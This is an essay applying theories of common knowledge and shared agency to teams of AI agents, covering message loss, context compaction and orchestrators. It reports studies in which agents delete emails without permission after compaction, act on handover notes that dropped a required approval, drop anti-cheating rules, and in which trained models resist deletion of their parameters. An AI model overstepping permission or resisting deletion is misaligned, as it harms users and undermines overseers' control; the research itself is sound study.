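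*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses an old puzzle to show how much can depend on common knowledge. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father now says this aloud to them both and asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was the muddy one. Since he didn't know, she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and the second time both say yes. The father told them something they each knew already, but saying it in front of both made it common knowledge. If he had told each child privately, they could never have worked it out.

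The philosopher David Lewis explained in 1969 how people with finite minds can have knowledge with infinitely many levels. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out his account, something is common knowledge in a group if there is a public event, such as the father's announcement, that meets these conditions:

- Everyone knows that the event happened.
- Anyone who knows this can infer that everyone knows it.
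- Anyone who knows this can also infer the thing in question.
- The members know that they share standards of reasoning and background information, so that each can expect the others to draw the same conclusions.

All the higher levels follow from these conditions. Nobody has to think through each level, because Lewis requires only that people have reason to believe it.

Joint action seems to need common knowledge because each person's plans depend on the other's. If Liz and Robert lose each other in a department store, Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go only if she expects him to, so he has to consider what she expects of him, and so on. Common knowledge that they will meet on the second floor would settle all of these expectations at once.

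### The coordinated attack problem

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. The first general proposes an attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but won't attack without knowing that it arrived, and so on.

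Halpern and Moses prove that no number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan guarantees one, and n is the smallest number of delivered messages with which it can work. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if it didn't arrive. So n − 1 messages would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of n. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but a guaranteed joint attack requires infinitely many levels.

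A and B would have the same problem if they had to change the date format at exactly the same moment. Messages between software agents may seldom get lost, but Halpern and Moses show that common knowledge is out of reach even when every message is sure to arrive, if it may take slightly longer than expected. This is because each further level of knowledge then takes more time. A shared clock can help. If A writes "I am sending this at noon", and both know that messages take at most a minute, they have common knowledge of the message at 12:01.

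Most teamwork doesn't need such exact timing. B's program could accept both date formats for a week, and then it would hardly matter when A made the change. The generals, too, can find a plan that makes a joint attack very likely if they know how often messengers get through.

### When one message in ten gets lost

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's email game shows that many confirmations can be no more useful than none. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat where their favourite chef is working. There is a 51% chance that he is at the north branch of a restaurant, and otherwise he is at the south branch. Each scores 2 if they meet where he is. Anyone who goes to the south branch alone scores −4, because the car park there is expensive. In every other case, a player scores 0.

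Only Lizzi knows where the chef is, and she emails Joanna only if he is at the south branch. Their computers automatically confirm every message, including confirmations. If one message in ten gets lost, they can reason as follows:

1. If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is at the north branch with a probability of 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49 × 0.1), or 91%. She goes north.
2. Suppose Lizzi has sent her email but received no confirmation. Either the email got lost (probability 0.1), or Joanna's confirmation did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that Joanna received nothing, and will go north, is therefore 0.1/0.19, or 53%. Even if Joanna would otherwise go south, Lizzi can expect only 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 4, or about −1.2, from going south. Going north scores 0, so she goes north.
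3. If Joanna has received the email but nothing after it, there is likewise a 53% chance that her confirmation got lost and that Lizzi is going north. She goes north too.

The same reasoning applies after any finite number of confirmations, so they never meet at the south branch. Rubinstein found this hard to reconcile with how we would expect people to act.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker notion than common knowledge. Something is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on. Suppose the computers send no confirmations. If Lizzi's email arrives, Joanna is certain that the chef is at the south branch, and Lizzi is 90% sure that Joanna has the email. His location is then common 0.9-belief. Lizzi can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 from going south, so she goes, and Joanna goes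 whenever the email arrives. This works as long as p is above two thirds, because 2p − 4(1 − p) is then above zero.

Automatic confirmations therefore make things worse. When Lizzi expects one and doesn't get it, her confidence that Joanna has the email falls from 90% to 47%. The philosopher Harvey Lederman traces the puzzle to the assumption that it is common knowledge between the players that both are rational. If Joanna thinks it likely enough that Lizzi will simply go south after a few messages, the two can meet there. A and B may be in this position, since neither has much reason to think the other would follow Rubinstein's argument to the end.

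### Public events for agents

Halpern and Moses take from Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall two ways for a group to gain common knowledge. Its members may belong to the same community, such as licensed drivers, who all know what a red light means, or they may be present together when something happens. For programs, the equivalent of belonging to a community is having the same information from the start. A common system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, can provide this. But it should include a statement that every agent on the project has the same instructions. Otherwise, A can read the date format there and have no reason to think that B has read it too.

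A broadcast message is closer to the father's announcement, as long as each recipient can see who else received it. If a lead agent sends A and B the same message separately, without telling either one about the other, they are like the children the father takes aside.

A shared file does not by itself create common knowledge between agents A and B if they have separate context windows, because B doesn't know what is in the file until B reads it. By contrast, if several processors know only what is in a memory they all share, anything one of them knows is common knowledge. A shared file works better if A and B both know that neither can go on without opening it, as in Xue and colleagues' system.

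One argument against common knowledge applies to most public events but not to text. Lederman, who doubts that people ever achieve common knowledge, imagines Alice and Bob looking at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. For all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob, and if it does, then for all he knows it looks 298 cm tall to her. If the chain continues, they can't even have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Daniel Immerman replies that the chain breaks if there are gaps between the heights they consider possible. Two agents that read "2026-03-04" in a file receive exactly the same characters, so there is no similar chain of slightly different dates.

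An agent can doubt whether another agent has read a message and still has it. B may not have opened a message in its mailbox, or a context reset may have removed one that B did read. After such a reset, A and B no longer have common knowledge of the message, although A's context window hasn't changed and A may go on as before. If A knows that B's context could be reset at any time, they may never have had common knowledge of the message.

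Someone could also edit the log of their messages to show falsely that B accepted a proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out that an announcement has to be true to produce common knowledge, and otherwise produces only common belief. A and B might both trust the edited log and work together smoothly because of an acceptance that never happened.

### Whether copies need to communicate

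Copies of one model meet one of Lewis's conditions unusually well, since they have the same habits of reasoning and much the same background knowledge. If A and B know they are copies, each has good reason to expect the other to draw the same conclusions from a public event, though they still need such an event to gain common knowledge.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) makes the condition precise with an example. One agent starts with the number 0 and another with 1, and both numbers are common knowledge. The first agent must choose one of the two numbers, and its strategy is to pick either the smaller or the larger. Its choice is common knowledge only if its strategy is also common knowledge. For example, if it is common knowledge that the agent always picks the smaller number, then its choice is common knowledge without any exchange of messages.

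A and B would have this kind of knowledge from being copies only if each could predict what it would do in the other's place. GPT-5.2 couldn't do this when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was a copy. It signalled as if the two had a convention. Even with a perfect prediction, B wouldn't know what only A has read. Agents that know they are copies can therefore skip some messages about how to respond to shared information, but they still need messages to pass on new information.

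### Common ground in conversation

People rarely work through, level by level, what each knows about the other's knowledge. They rely on common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation jointly take for granted and build on. *AI and World Models* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, explains that each person has their own representation of the common ground and adds to it with every utterance. These representations can therefore come to differ without anyone noticing.

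Clark used the term "grounding" for the work people do to keep their understanding of a conversation aligned. One person presents something and the other accepts it, for example by saying "okay" or giving a reply that makes sense only if they understood. A listener who didn't understand can ask, and a speaker who notices a misunderstanding can repair it. People do this only until they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, note that air traffic control may require perfect accuracy, while a chat in a checkout queue needs only polite attention.

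Requests for clarification are fairly rare. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites 418 in 11,800 turns of English dialogue, or about 3.5%. Repair depends on the medium. According to *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025), chatbots often allow only repairs that the other party prompts, because the two sides have to take turns. A can correct itself before B answers by sending a second message, although B may already have acted on the first.

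If A tells B that the server will send dates as year, month and day, B could accept by repeating the sentence. B would give better evidence of understanding by replying that it will show 2026-03-04 as the fourth of March. Such checks matter because the meaning of messages between agents can drift over several rounds without an obvious error at any step, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns.

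### How well language models build common ground

Zeng and colleagues adapted a classic experiment by Clark. A director describes 12 baskets that have no obvious names, and a matcher has to find them among 16 and put them in the right order. The pair does this for four rounds, with the same baskets in a different order each time. Human pairs got about 80% right in the first round and over 90% in the last, and they needed fewer and fewer words; one pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent".

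By contrast, the average accuracy of pairs of GPT-5.2 agents fell from 92% to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. The matcher typically repeated the director's whole description when it placed a basket. Sometimes the director added new details to a description that had already worked, or described the baskets in the wrong order. When the director was GPT-5.2 and the matcher was a person, accuracy fell even faster.

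These agents ran with reasoning switched off, so that people wouldn't have to wait for them. With reasoning on, pairs of agents got between 92% and 100% right in the last round. Zeng and colleagues ran each of these settings at most twice and saw no steady improvement, but scores this high leave little room for it. The agents remained wordy, which is better evidence that they weren't building on earlier rounds. Pairs of different models did worse, ending between 8% and 63%. Zeng and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which AI pairs became more accurate and more consistent in their wording over 50 rounds, with feedback after each choice. So models can settle on shared descriptions in some conditions. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the leading models.

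When talking with people, models often have the opposite fault and take common ground for granted. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding by Omar Shaikh and colleagues that models ask for clarification and acknowledge what the other has said far less than people do. The paper also warns that a user who answers clarifying questions may feel understood and check the final answer less carefully. GPT-5.2's constant confirmations don't contradict the finding, because Zeng and colleagues had told it to confirm when necessary and it confirmed even when there was no need.

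Agents also have difficulty remembering what the other party accepted. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down sales pitches without asking. The user either accepts or moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should turn it down if the user accepted and ask first if not. Four smaller models with various memory systems got both cases right at most 23% of the time. When given the full conversation, they got both right at most 14% of the time.

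When two complete personal assistants kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. Chen and colleagues then added a record of who had proposed what and whether the other party had accepted, and a check before any important action. With the full conversation, these additions raised the score from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 13% to 49% for Qwen3.8-Flash.

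Moving on without answering a proposal can also be a way of accepting it. In a sample of real chats that Chen and colleagues examined, users implicitly accepted 41% of proposals and ignored 24%. An assistant can't always distinguish implicit acceptance from being ignored. A and B could have the same problem if A proposes to delete the old table and B answers only about time zones. If A's notes later list the deletion as agreed, A will act on common ground that B doesn't share.

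None of these experiments measures how many levels of knowledge agents have about each other. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) outlines a way to study this, in which several agents have to align their beliefs about keys and doors by talking.

### Whether shared intention needs common knowledge

Perhaps joint action should not require common knowledge, given how hard it is to reach. In *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, Blomberg (2016) argues that philosophers who explain joint action in terms of individual intentions have mostly taken this condition for granted. Without it, people can still be jointly responsible for what they do and treat each other as partners instead of tools. In *An account of Boeschian cooperative behaviour*, Blomberg argues that either the condition is unnecessary or these philosophers fail to explain intentional joint action.

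The case of a lost message makes this plausible. Suppose A and B have read each other's plans, adjust to each other and help when something goes wrong, but B's last confirmation never reached A. Receiving it would change nothing they do, so it would be strange if their work became joint only then. Ludwig's neighbours, who each sing the anthem at the window without realising that the others know, are a harder case for Blomberg. But the only thing missing may be that they don't treat each other as partners, and one or two levels of knowledge might be enough to change that.

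Bratman could accept this, since he claims only that his conditions are sufficient. Unread messages and context resets would then count against a shared intention only if they kept A and B from taking each other's plans into account. Researchers could check this by looking at each agent's context window at the time it acted. Gilbert can't give up the condition so easily, because on her account the parties bind themselves by openly expressing their readiness. If B's "yes" never reaches A, the two may share an intention in Bratman's sense without having a joint commitment.

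## What happens to a joint commitment when an agent loses its memory

Suppose B's "yes" does reach A, and the two have agreed to write all dates as 2026-03-04. An hour later, B's context window is full. B writes a summary of its work, the software deletes the rest, and B continues from the summary, which lists finished and unfinished screens but omits the agreement. B then installs a calendar that requires 04/03/2026 and changes its program to match. When customers start seeing wrong dates, A writes that the two had agreed on a format, but nothing in B's context window confirms this.

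B may have broken the agreement, or the reset may have released B from it. Or B may never have made the agreement, because the agent that made it no longer exists.

### Lapsed or still in force

On the planning view, a shared intention consists of A's and B's own intentions, so it ends when B's does. B's intention could outlast the deleted text if something else kept B to the agreed format, such as rereading the server's code before every edit. But B chose its calendar without taking any such plan into account, so its intention seems to be gone. A still has its own intention and goes on relying on B. At most, Bratman could say that B still owes A something for its earlier assurance.

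If no party can end a joint commitment alone, as Gilbert holds, forgetting seems to release nobody. A and B needed common knowledge to make the commitment, but losing that knowledge later doesn't undo it. B's part also can't expire while A's continues, because on Gilbert's account the parties' individual commitments last only as long as the joint one does. A's promise to write to B before changing anything about dates also remains in force. B no longer knows that it could complain if A broke the promise, but B can still be owed the message, just as a lender who has forgotten a loan can still be owed the money.

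Gilbert's exception for people who can't go on doesn't cover B, which doesn't know that it is failing to do anything and can comply again once A reminds it. A and B could agree at the outset that their agreement lapses at a context reset unless both have it in their notes. Without such an understanding, if B is still the same party, it still has the commitment and has failed to keep it.

### Forgetting, amnesia and new office-holders

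A man who forgets that he promised to meet a friend for lunch has still let her down, but he usually remembers when she phones. A's complaint can't restore B's memory in this way. B receives it as new information and has to decide whether to believe it.

Amnesia is a closer comparison. A woman who loses all memory of the past year still has to repay a loan she took out during that year, though nobody should blame her for missing a payment before the bank tells her about the loan. Nobody doubts that she is the borrower, because her body, name and bank account are the same. B still runs on the same model after its reset, but a thousand other agents may run on it too, and the software could have given B's summary to any of them.

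A new head of a city's housing department has to honour contracts that her predecessor signed, even if she has never heard of them. Her obligation depends neither on remembering the contracts nor on being the person who signed them. However, her predecessor could commit the department only because the city had given the post that power, and she accepted the post knowing that it came with existing contracts. B's user may have assigned B a part of the job without considering whether B's promises would pass to the next agent that takes over that part.

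### Who made the agreement

Philosophers have begun to ask which entity, if any, has the mental states that a language model seems to express. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss several candidates, including:

- the model itself
- a physical instance, which is a piece of hardware running the model
- a virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware.

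Beckmann and Butlin find the virtual instance more plausible than the model or the hardware. To produce each new token, the model draws on internal states it computed for earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier positions, and they argue that these links can carry something like beliefs and intentions. When a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually recomputes the states from the transcript, and they come out almost identical. A different model would compute different states. If it took over halfway through the couplet about the carrot, it might plan to end with "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a change of model probably brings a new mind.

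B's reset falls between these cases. The model is the same, but it computes its states from a summary, so nothing replaces the state that carried the agreement. This suggests that B is now a new virtual instance. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead identifies the party to a conversation with a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory. Beckmann and Butlin explain that, on his view, the thread can survive even a change of model, because each stage takes over the conversation from the last. Compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), so it is unclear whether a summary is enough to continue the thread.

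B's manner can't settle whether it is the same party. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, argues that people may recognise a model's character without having identified any lasting individual. They can likewise recognise David Gilmour's style in another guitarist's solo, but that guitarist isn't bound by Gilmour's contracts. B's own opinion can't settle the question either, because training can change it. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained five models to regard themselves as their parameters together with their tools, access and memory. These models rejected the deletion of their parameters in 19% to 70% of responses. Four of the five did so less often than versions trained to identify with the parameters alone.

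Perhaps the party to a joint commitment is the agent together with its notes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats an agent's memory, including its commitments, as part of its continuing identity. But if an agent were bound only by the commitments in its notes, it could release itself from an inconvenient promise by leaving it out of the next summary. Gilbert's rule doesn't allow a party to release itself without the other's agreement.

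The party could also be whoever has a certain role. Gilbert allows joint commitments between people who don't know of each other as individuals, and in *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009) she notes that people can be parties to a shared intention because of a general feature they have. A may have made its agreement with whichever agent maintains the booking program. This reading fits the purpose of the agreement best, since A needs the program to read its dates and has no reason to care which instance writes the code. But the reading works only if the user gave B the authority to make agreements that its successors would inherit.

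### Successors and copies

OpenAI's agents faced a similar problem in July 2026, in a handover between two agents with the same task. Suppose that B stops altogether and the user gives its files to a fresh instance, or that the user copies B, with its full context window, to finish sooner. What happens to the agreement depends on who made it:

| If the party is | B continues from a summary without the agreement | A fresh instance takes over B's files | The user copies B into two |
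|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Still committed, like every other agent running on the model | Committed | Both committed |
| The virtual instance | Probably a new party without the commitment | Not committed unless it makes its own agreement | Both have an equal claim to be the party |
| The thread | Committed if a summary can continue the thread | Committed if the files can continue the thread | Both have an equal claim to be the party |
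| The role | Committed | Committed | Committed together if they share the role |
| The agent with its notes | Not committed if no note contains the agreement | Committed to whatever the files record | Both committed |

The first row is hard to accept because it implies that an agent at another company would have an obligation to A to use a particular date format, even if the two had never exchanged a message.

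Copying an agent causes trouble even when both copies know about the agreement. B had promised to convert the old bookings. If each copy inherited a separate promise, A could demand two conversions, and the second might damage the results of the first. It makes more sense for the copies to owe A one conversion between them. But A should warn both copies before it changes the format, since neither will know what A told the other. If one copy tells A to go ahead, A still doesn't have the other's consent.

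Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, raise the same problem for the law. They imagine an agent that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether these are 18 agents or one. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, which could act only by using a secure digital certificate. If such a company made an agreement with A, resets and copying wouldn't change who was committed. Unlike B, the company would also have money to lose if it broke its word. But A's partner would then be the company, whichever agents were running it.

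### Summaries and handover notes

Programmers call this kind of reset compaction. The software usually starts it when the context window is 90% to 95% full (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*).

*RECAP* (2026) uses a prompt to get a summary of progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps "for another agent that will resume the original task". This wording is meant to make the summary useful, so it doesn't show that B becomes a different agent. After B writes the summary, the software restores the original task word for word and adds the latest step. An agreement B made with A before that step would survive only if B mentioned it in the summary.

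An agent can also keep information in files that it rereads later. The task list entry "convert the old bookings" would survive a reset, but B might not learn from the entry that it had promised A to do this. Handover notes have a similar weakness. A shortened sample in *Handoff Debt* (2026) lists the changed files, the latest test and its result, remaining doubts and a recommended next action. It has no heading for agreements with other agents.

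### What gets lost

In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary omitted 19% of the users' requirements. It omitted 6.2% of those about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent can also recover much of what it was building from its files, while an instruction about how to work may exist only in the conversation. If the same holds for agreements, B could probably work out the date format from the server's code, but not that A had promised to write before changing it.

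The losses grow with each summary. In a test where agents rebuilt existing programs, the task included three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, although the agents were instructed to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. The scores of the two models with the largest context windows hardly depended on how often they had to summarise, so an agent can score well even when its summaries omit the rules.

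Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested handovers in 56 small games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain of eight had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds. Agents that received the full record of earlier rounds did as well as the single agent, so changing the agent did not itself reduce learning. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was greatest. This gives B a reason to write each summary from its original messages with A.

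Omissions from a summary can change what an agent does. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent was told to suggest emails to delete but wait for permission before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted no emails before compaction. After compaction, it deleted some in 30 of them, and the summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

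In a broader test, summaries and other ways of shortening the context preserved 17% of such instructions on average. Keeping them in a separate list preserved more than 90%. None of these experiments tested an agreement between two agents. A list taken only from the user's messages, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would leave out what A and B had promised each other.

An agent can also drop a promise without a reset. In Wei and colleagues' simulated office, models sometimes failed to carry out promises that nobody had cancelled. This happened in 8% to 64% of runs, depending on the model. Some of these failures occurred because a request lacked information the model needed.

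### Record and commitment

A handover note can mention an agreement without presenting it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied workflows in which one agent finds that an action still needs approval, and another agent acts on a handover note. In one example, the note calls the approval a formality, and the second agent asks to go ahead. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of notes no longer presented the missing approval as a reason to stop.

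Sun and colleagues then repaired the damaged notes by adding that the action must wait, what was missing, who could provide it and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the second agent to check for authorisation reduced them to 1.6% even when the notes were left damaged. So B might use the right format because it had a general instruction to check the server's code, even though its notes no longer recorded the agreement as binding.

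Notes can also omit who may change an arrangement. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which memory software kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how to use it in 48 of 49 combinations of software and model. B's notes might similarly contain the date format but not that B needs A's consent to change it. Wei and colleagues found a different problem when they gave models a record that correctly named the person they owed a promise but didn't include whether that person had cancelled it. Three of four models then carried out cancelled promises more often than they had without the record. For Gemma-4-12B, the rate rose from 53% to 74%.

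On Gilbert's account, a written record is only evidence of a commitment, just as a library's list of loans is only evidence of what readers owe. On the planning view, a note can also help sustain B's intention if B consults it, treats the format as settled and rejects calendars that don't fit. A note in a file that B never opens does nothing to preserve the intention.

A successor could avoid much of the uncertainty by writing to A to say that it has taken over the booking program, has read about the date format and will keep to it. If A accepts, the two have a new agreement, regardless of whether the successor was party to the old one. But B can't do this if nothing in its summary indicates that there was an agreement, so A would have to repeat the terms when it learns of the reset.

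## Agents that work under an orchestrator

So far, neither A nor B has had authority over the other. Bratman's account is meant for cases like this, such as two people singing a duet or taking a walk together. It excludes groups with someone in charge, such as an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. Most deployed agent teams are more like the school trip, because an orchestrator assigns the tasks. In Claude Code, the agent that starts a team leads it for the whole session and can't pass leadership to a teammate. To decide whether such agents act together, we need an account that allows for authority and for workers that may have no interest in the overall goal.

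### How an orchestrator divides the work

Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes four ways to coordinate agents. Subagents do side tasks for a main agent, and teams of agents have a lead. In "dynamic workflows", a script contains the plan, runs many workers and checks their results against each other. Users can also start several agents and do the coordinating themselves.

The research tool that Anthropic described in June 2025 is a typical orchestrator with workers. According to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, it works like this:

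1. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question.
2. It starts three to five specialised workers, which investigate different parts of the question at the same time.
3. It combines their findings into one answer.
4. A separate step adds the citations.

Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend that instructions to a worker cover the objective, the expected output, the tools and the limits of the task. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with an empty conversation, but a "fork" starts with a copy of the main agent's whole conversation. Anthropic explains that in both cases only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent. If the subagent notices something odd and leaves it out of that message, the main agent won't find out. Subagents can write to each other only if the main agent has named them, while members of an agent team can always do so.

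On Anthropic's own research tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent and cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. The number of tokens alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance on one of the tests, so much of the team's advantage may come from reading more. Dividing a search among several agents can also make it faster, whether or not they are acting jointly.

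Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* warned that orchestrated teams were a poor fit for jobs in which all agents need the same context or the parts of the work depend heavily on each other. It added that agents were not yet good at delegating and coordinating in real time. Models have improved since then, but teams still often do worse than single agents at programming.

Some teams are much larger. Slides from UT Austin describe an experiment in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The experiment cost just under $20,000. In July 2026, one OpenAI agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

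### The captain and the painters

The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, starts with friends who are sailing from New York to Nova Scotia. On an earlier trip they coordinated badly in storms and took too long to decide whether to stop in Maine, so this time they make one of them captain. They are still sailing together. The captain has to ensure that everyone's plans mesh, as Bratman requires, but she can do this by giving an order where equals would have to bargain. For Shapiro, one person has authority over another within a joint activity if:

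- she intends that he adopt her directives as subplans and revise any plans that conflict with them
- he intends to do so
- both of these intentions are common knowledge.

A sailor who ignores an order without a good reason to reconsider therefore acts against his own intention to defer to the captain. This is irrational, but not necessarily wrong. A gang of bank robbers can have a leader in the same sense.

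The friends all want to reach Nova Scotia, but in Shapiro's next example the participants don't care about the result. Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them, then has Baker scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will get paid anyway. Shapiro concludes that Baker never intended that they paint the house, because if he had, he would have picked up a brush, told Abel or tried to change Charlie's mind. But if Charlie stays and they finish, Shapiro thinks they have intentionally painted the house together. If Abel had promised to pay only for a finished house, both would have had a reason to intend that they paint it, however much they disliked him.

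Baker and Charlie share a plan. According to Shapiro, a group shares a plan if someone designed it, at least in part, so that the members could do something together by following it, and the members accept it. In a large group, only most members need to accept it. The members act together if they also follow their parts intentionally and settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and if all this is common knowledge. To accept the plan, Baker must be prepared to do his own scraping and to let Charlie paint. He needn't know the whole plan, but he must be able to find out about his own part and the parts of people he is likely to deal with.

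Men who take off their hats in church follow the same rule, but they don't normally share a plan, because nobody designed the rule to let them act together. Two agents that get their date format from a project's standing instructions might be like these men, but they would be more like the painters if someone had written the instructions so that the agents' programs would work together.

Shapiro's account suits large teams better than Bratman's. Bratman relies on each person's intention depending on the others', but if three people plan a party that any two of them could give, nobody's intention is decisive. In a company the size of Microsoft, most employees don't know of one another. Shapiro adds that people who never interact, such as a bookkeeper in Omaha and a telephone installer in Los Angeles with the same employer, can participate in a joint activity without working together. The Codex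 workers that each check one aspect of a code change may also be participating in a joint activity without working together.

Shapiro also allows for joint action in which nobody intends the joint result. For example, a parent might ask two children to pick up their toys, merely hoping that they will, and each child might do it only to please the parent. Shapiro thinks the children have still cleaned the room together, because the parent made a plan for them and they followed it. A team run by a script could therefore act jointly even if the script has no intentions.

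Shapiro's account covers more cases than Bratman's, but it explains less. Someone who intends the joint result has a reason to help when a partner gets stuck, whereas Baker didn't even tell Abel that Charlie was leaving. Shapiro accepts that planners have to make up for this with detailed guidance, supervision and ways to settle conflicts, which are much of what an orchestrator provides.

### Committing a group and acting through a proxy

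The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out that, for large groups, Gilbert doesn't require everyone to express readiness if an earlier shared activity has already established someone's authority to decide for the group.

An orchestrator could commit its workers in this way only if they had first accepted its authority. But a worker usually starts with the orchestrator's instructions already in its context window, so it has no earlier chance to accept that authority. Its first reply might count as acceptance, if a worker can express readiness at all. Shapiro objects that Gilbert demands too much even of people, since Baker and Charlie paint the house without any commitment to do so "as a body".

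Authority in a group can also outlast the person who holds it. The sailors might agree that whoever rented the boat is captain, which would make the captaincy an office that a new captain could take over without further bargaining. In Claude Code's teams, leadership belongs to one session rather than to an office. Anthropic warns that if the user resumes that session later, the lead may message teammates that no longer exist.

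*Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) explains how one person's act can count as another's. A company makes an announcement when its spokesperson reads out a statement, because the company has authorised her and the audience recognises her role. A proxy may have discretion. If a club leaves hiring to its president and she hires John Smith, the club has hired him, though its members intended only to hire staff. Proxies can appoint further proxies, as managers do when they hire people to represent a firm.

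A user might authorise an orchestrator, which authorises a worker, which orders a software licence from a supplier. The user has then bought a licence they may never have heard of. Claude Code limits such chains. A teammate agent can't consent on the user's behalf, and in one mode, if an agent reports that the user has approved something, the software treats that report as untrusted.

A proxy also needs agency of its own. *Proxy Responsibility*, a 2026 article, takes this to mean the capacity to act intentionally on the basis of autonomous decisions. A sceptic would deny that any worker has this capacity. Even if workers do have it, Ludwig's account explains more about whose act something is than about whether the workers act together. For example, two estate agents who each sell a house for the same owner are both her proxies, but they aren't selling anything together.

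### One orchestrator and three workers

Suppose a user gives the whole booking system to an orchestrator, which starts three workers. A is to add time zones to the dates the server sends, B is to change the program that shows those dates to customers, and C is to convert the old bookings.

In the first version, every worker's starting message states the overall goal, which is that customers see the right dates and times, and lists who is doing what. Workers can write to each other and object to instructions. The orchestrator tells C to take the time zone from the customer's home address. C finds that many customers have booked appointments at branches abroad, and objects that their times would be wrong. The orchestrator decides to use the branch's address instead, and orders A to include it with every date. A had planned to remove that address from the server's replies to shorten them, and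 now drops this plan.

The orchestrator acts much as the captain does, and the workers seem to accept its plan. So on Shapiro's account they act together, if they can accept plans at all. To find out whether they also share an intention, we can ask what A would do if C stopped halfway, as Charlie threatened to. If A finished the server and reported success, it would be like Baker. If A told the orchestrator that half the bookings were unconverted, or offered to convert them, that would be evidence that it intended the joint result. Bratman's account would then fit the team, with Shapiro's conditions for authority added. C's objection is already some evidence that C intends the joint result, though weaker evidence if it had instructions to report problems.

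In the second version, each worker sees only its own instructions, and nothing in its context window mentions other workers or customers. A has to add a time zone to each date, B has to read dates in the new format, and C receives a file of dates and addresses with a rule for converting the dates. C applies the rule to every line, and customers with bookings abroad see the wrong times.

The orchestrator designed this plan for all three workers, and each follows its part. But C can't be prepared to leave the server to A if it has no information that A exists, and the workers have no common knowledge of the plan. So they don't act together even on Shapiro's account. If a publisher sent each of three translators a third of a novel and told each that it was a complete story, the novel could get translated, but the translators would not have translated it together. Likewise, only the orchestrator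 or its user could intend the booking job as a whole.

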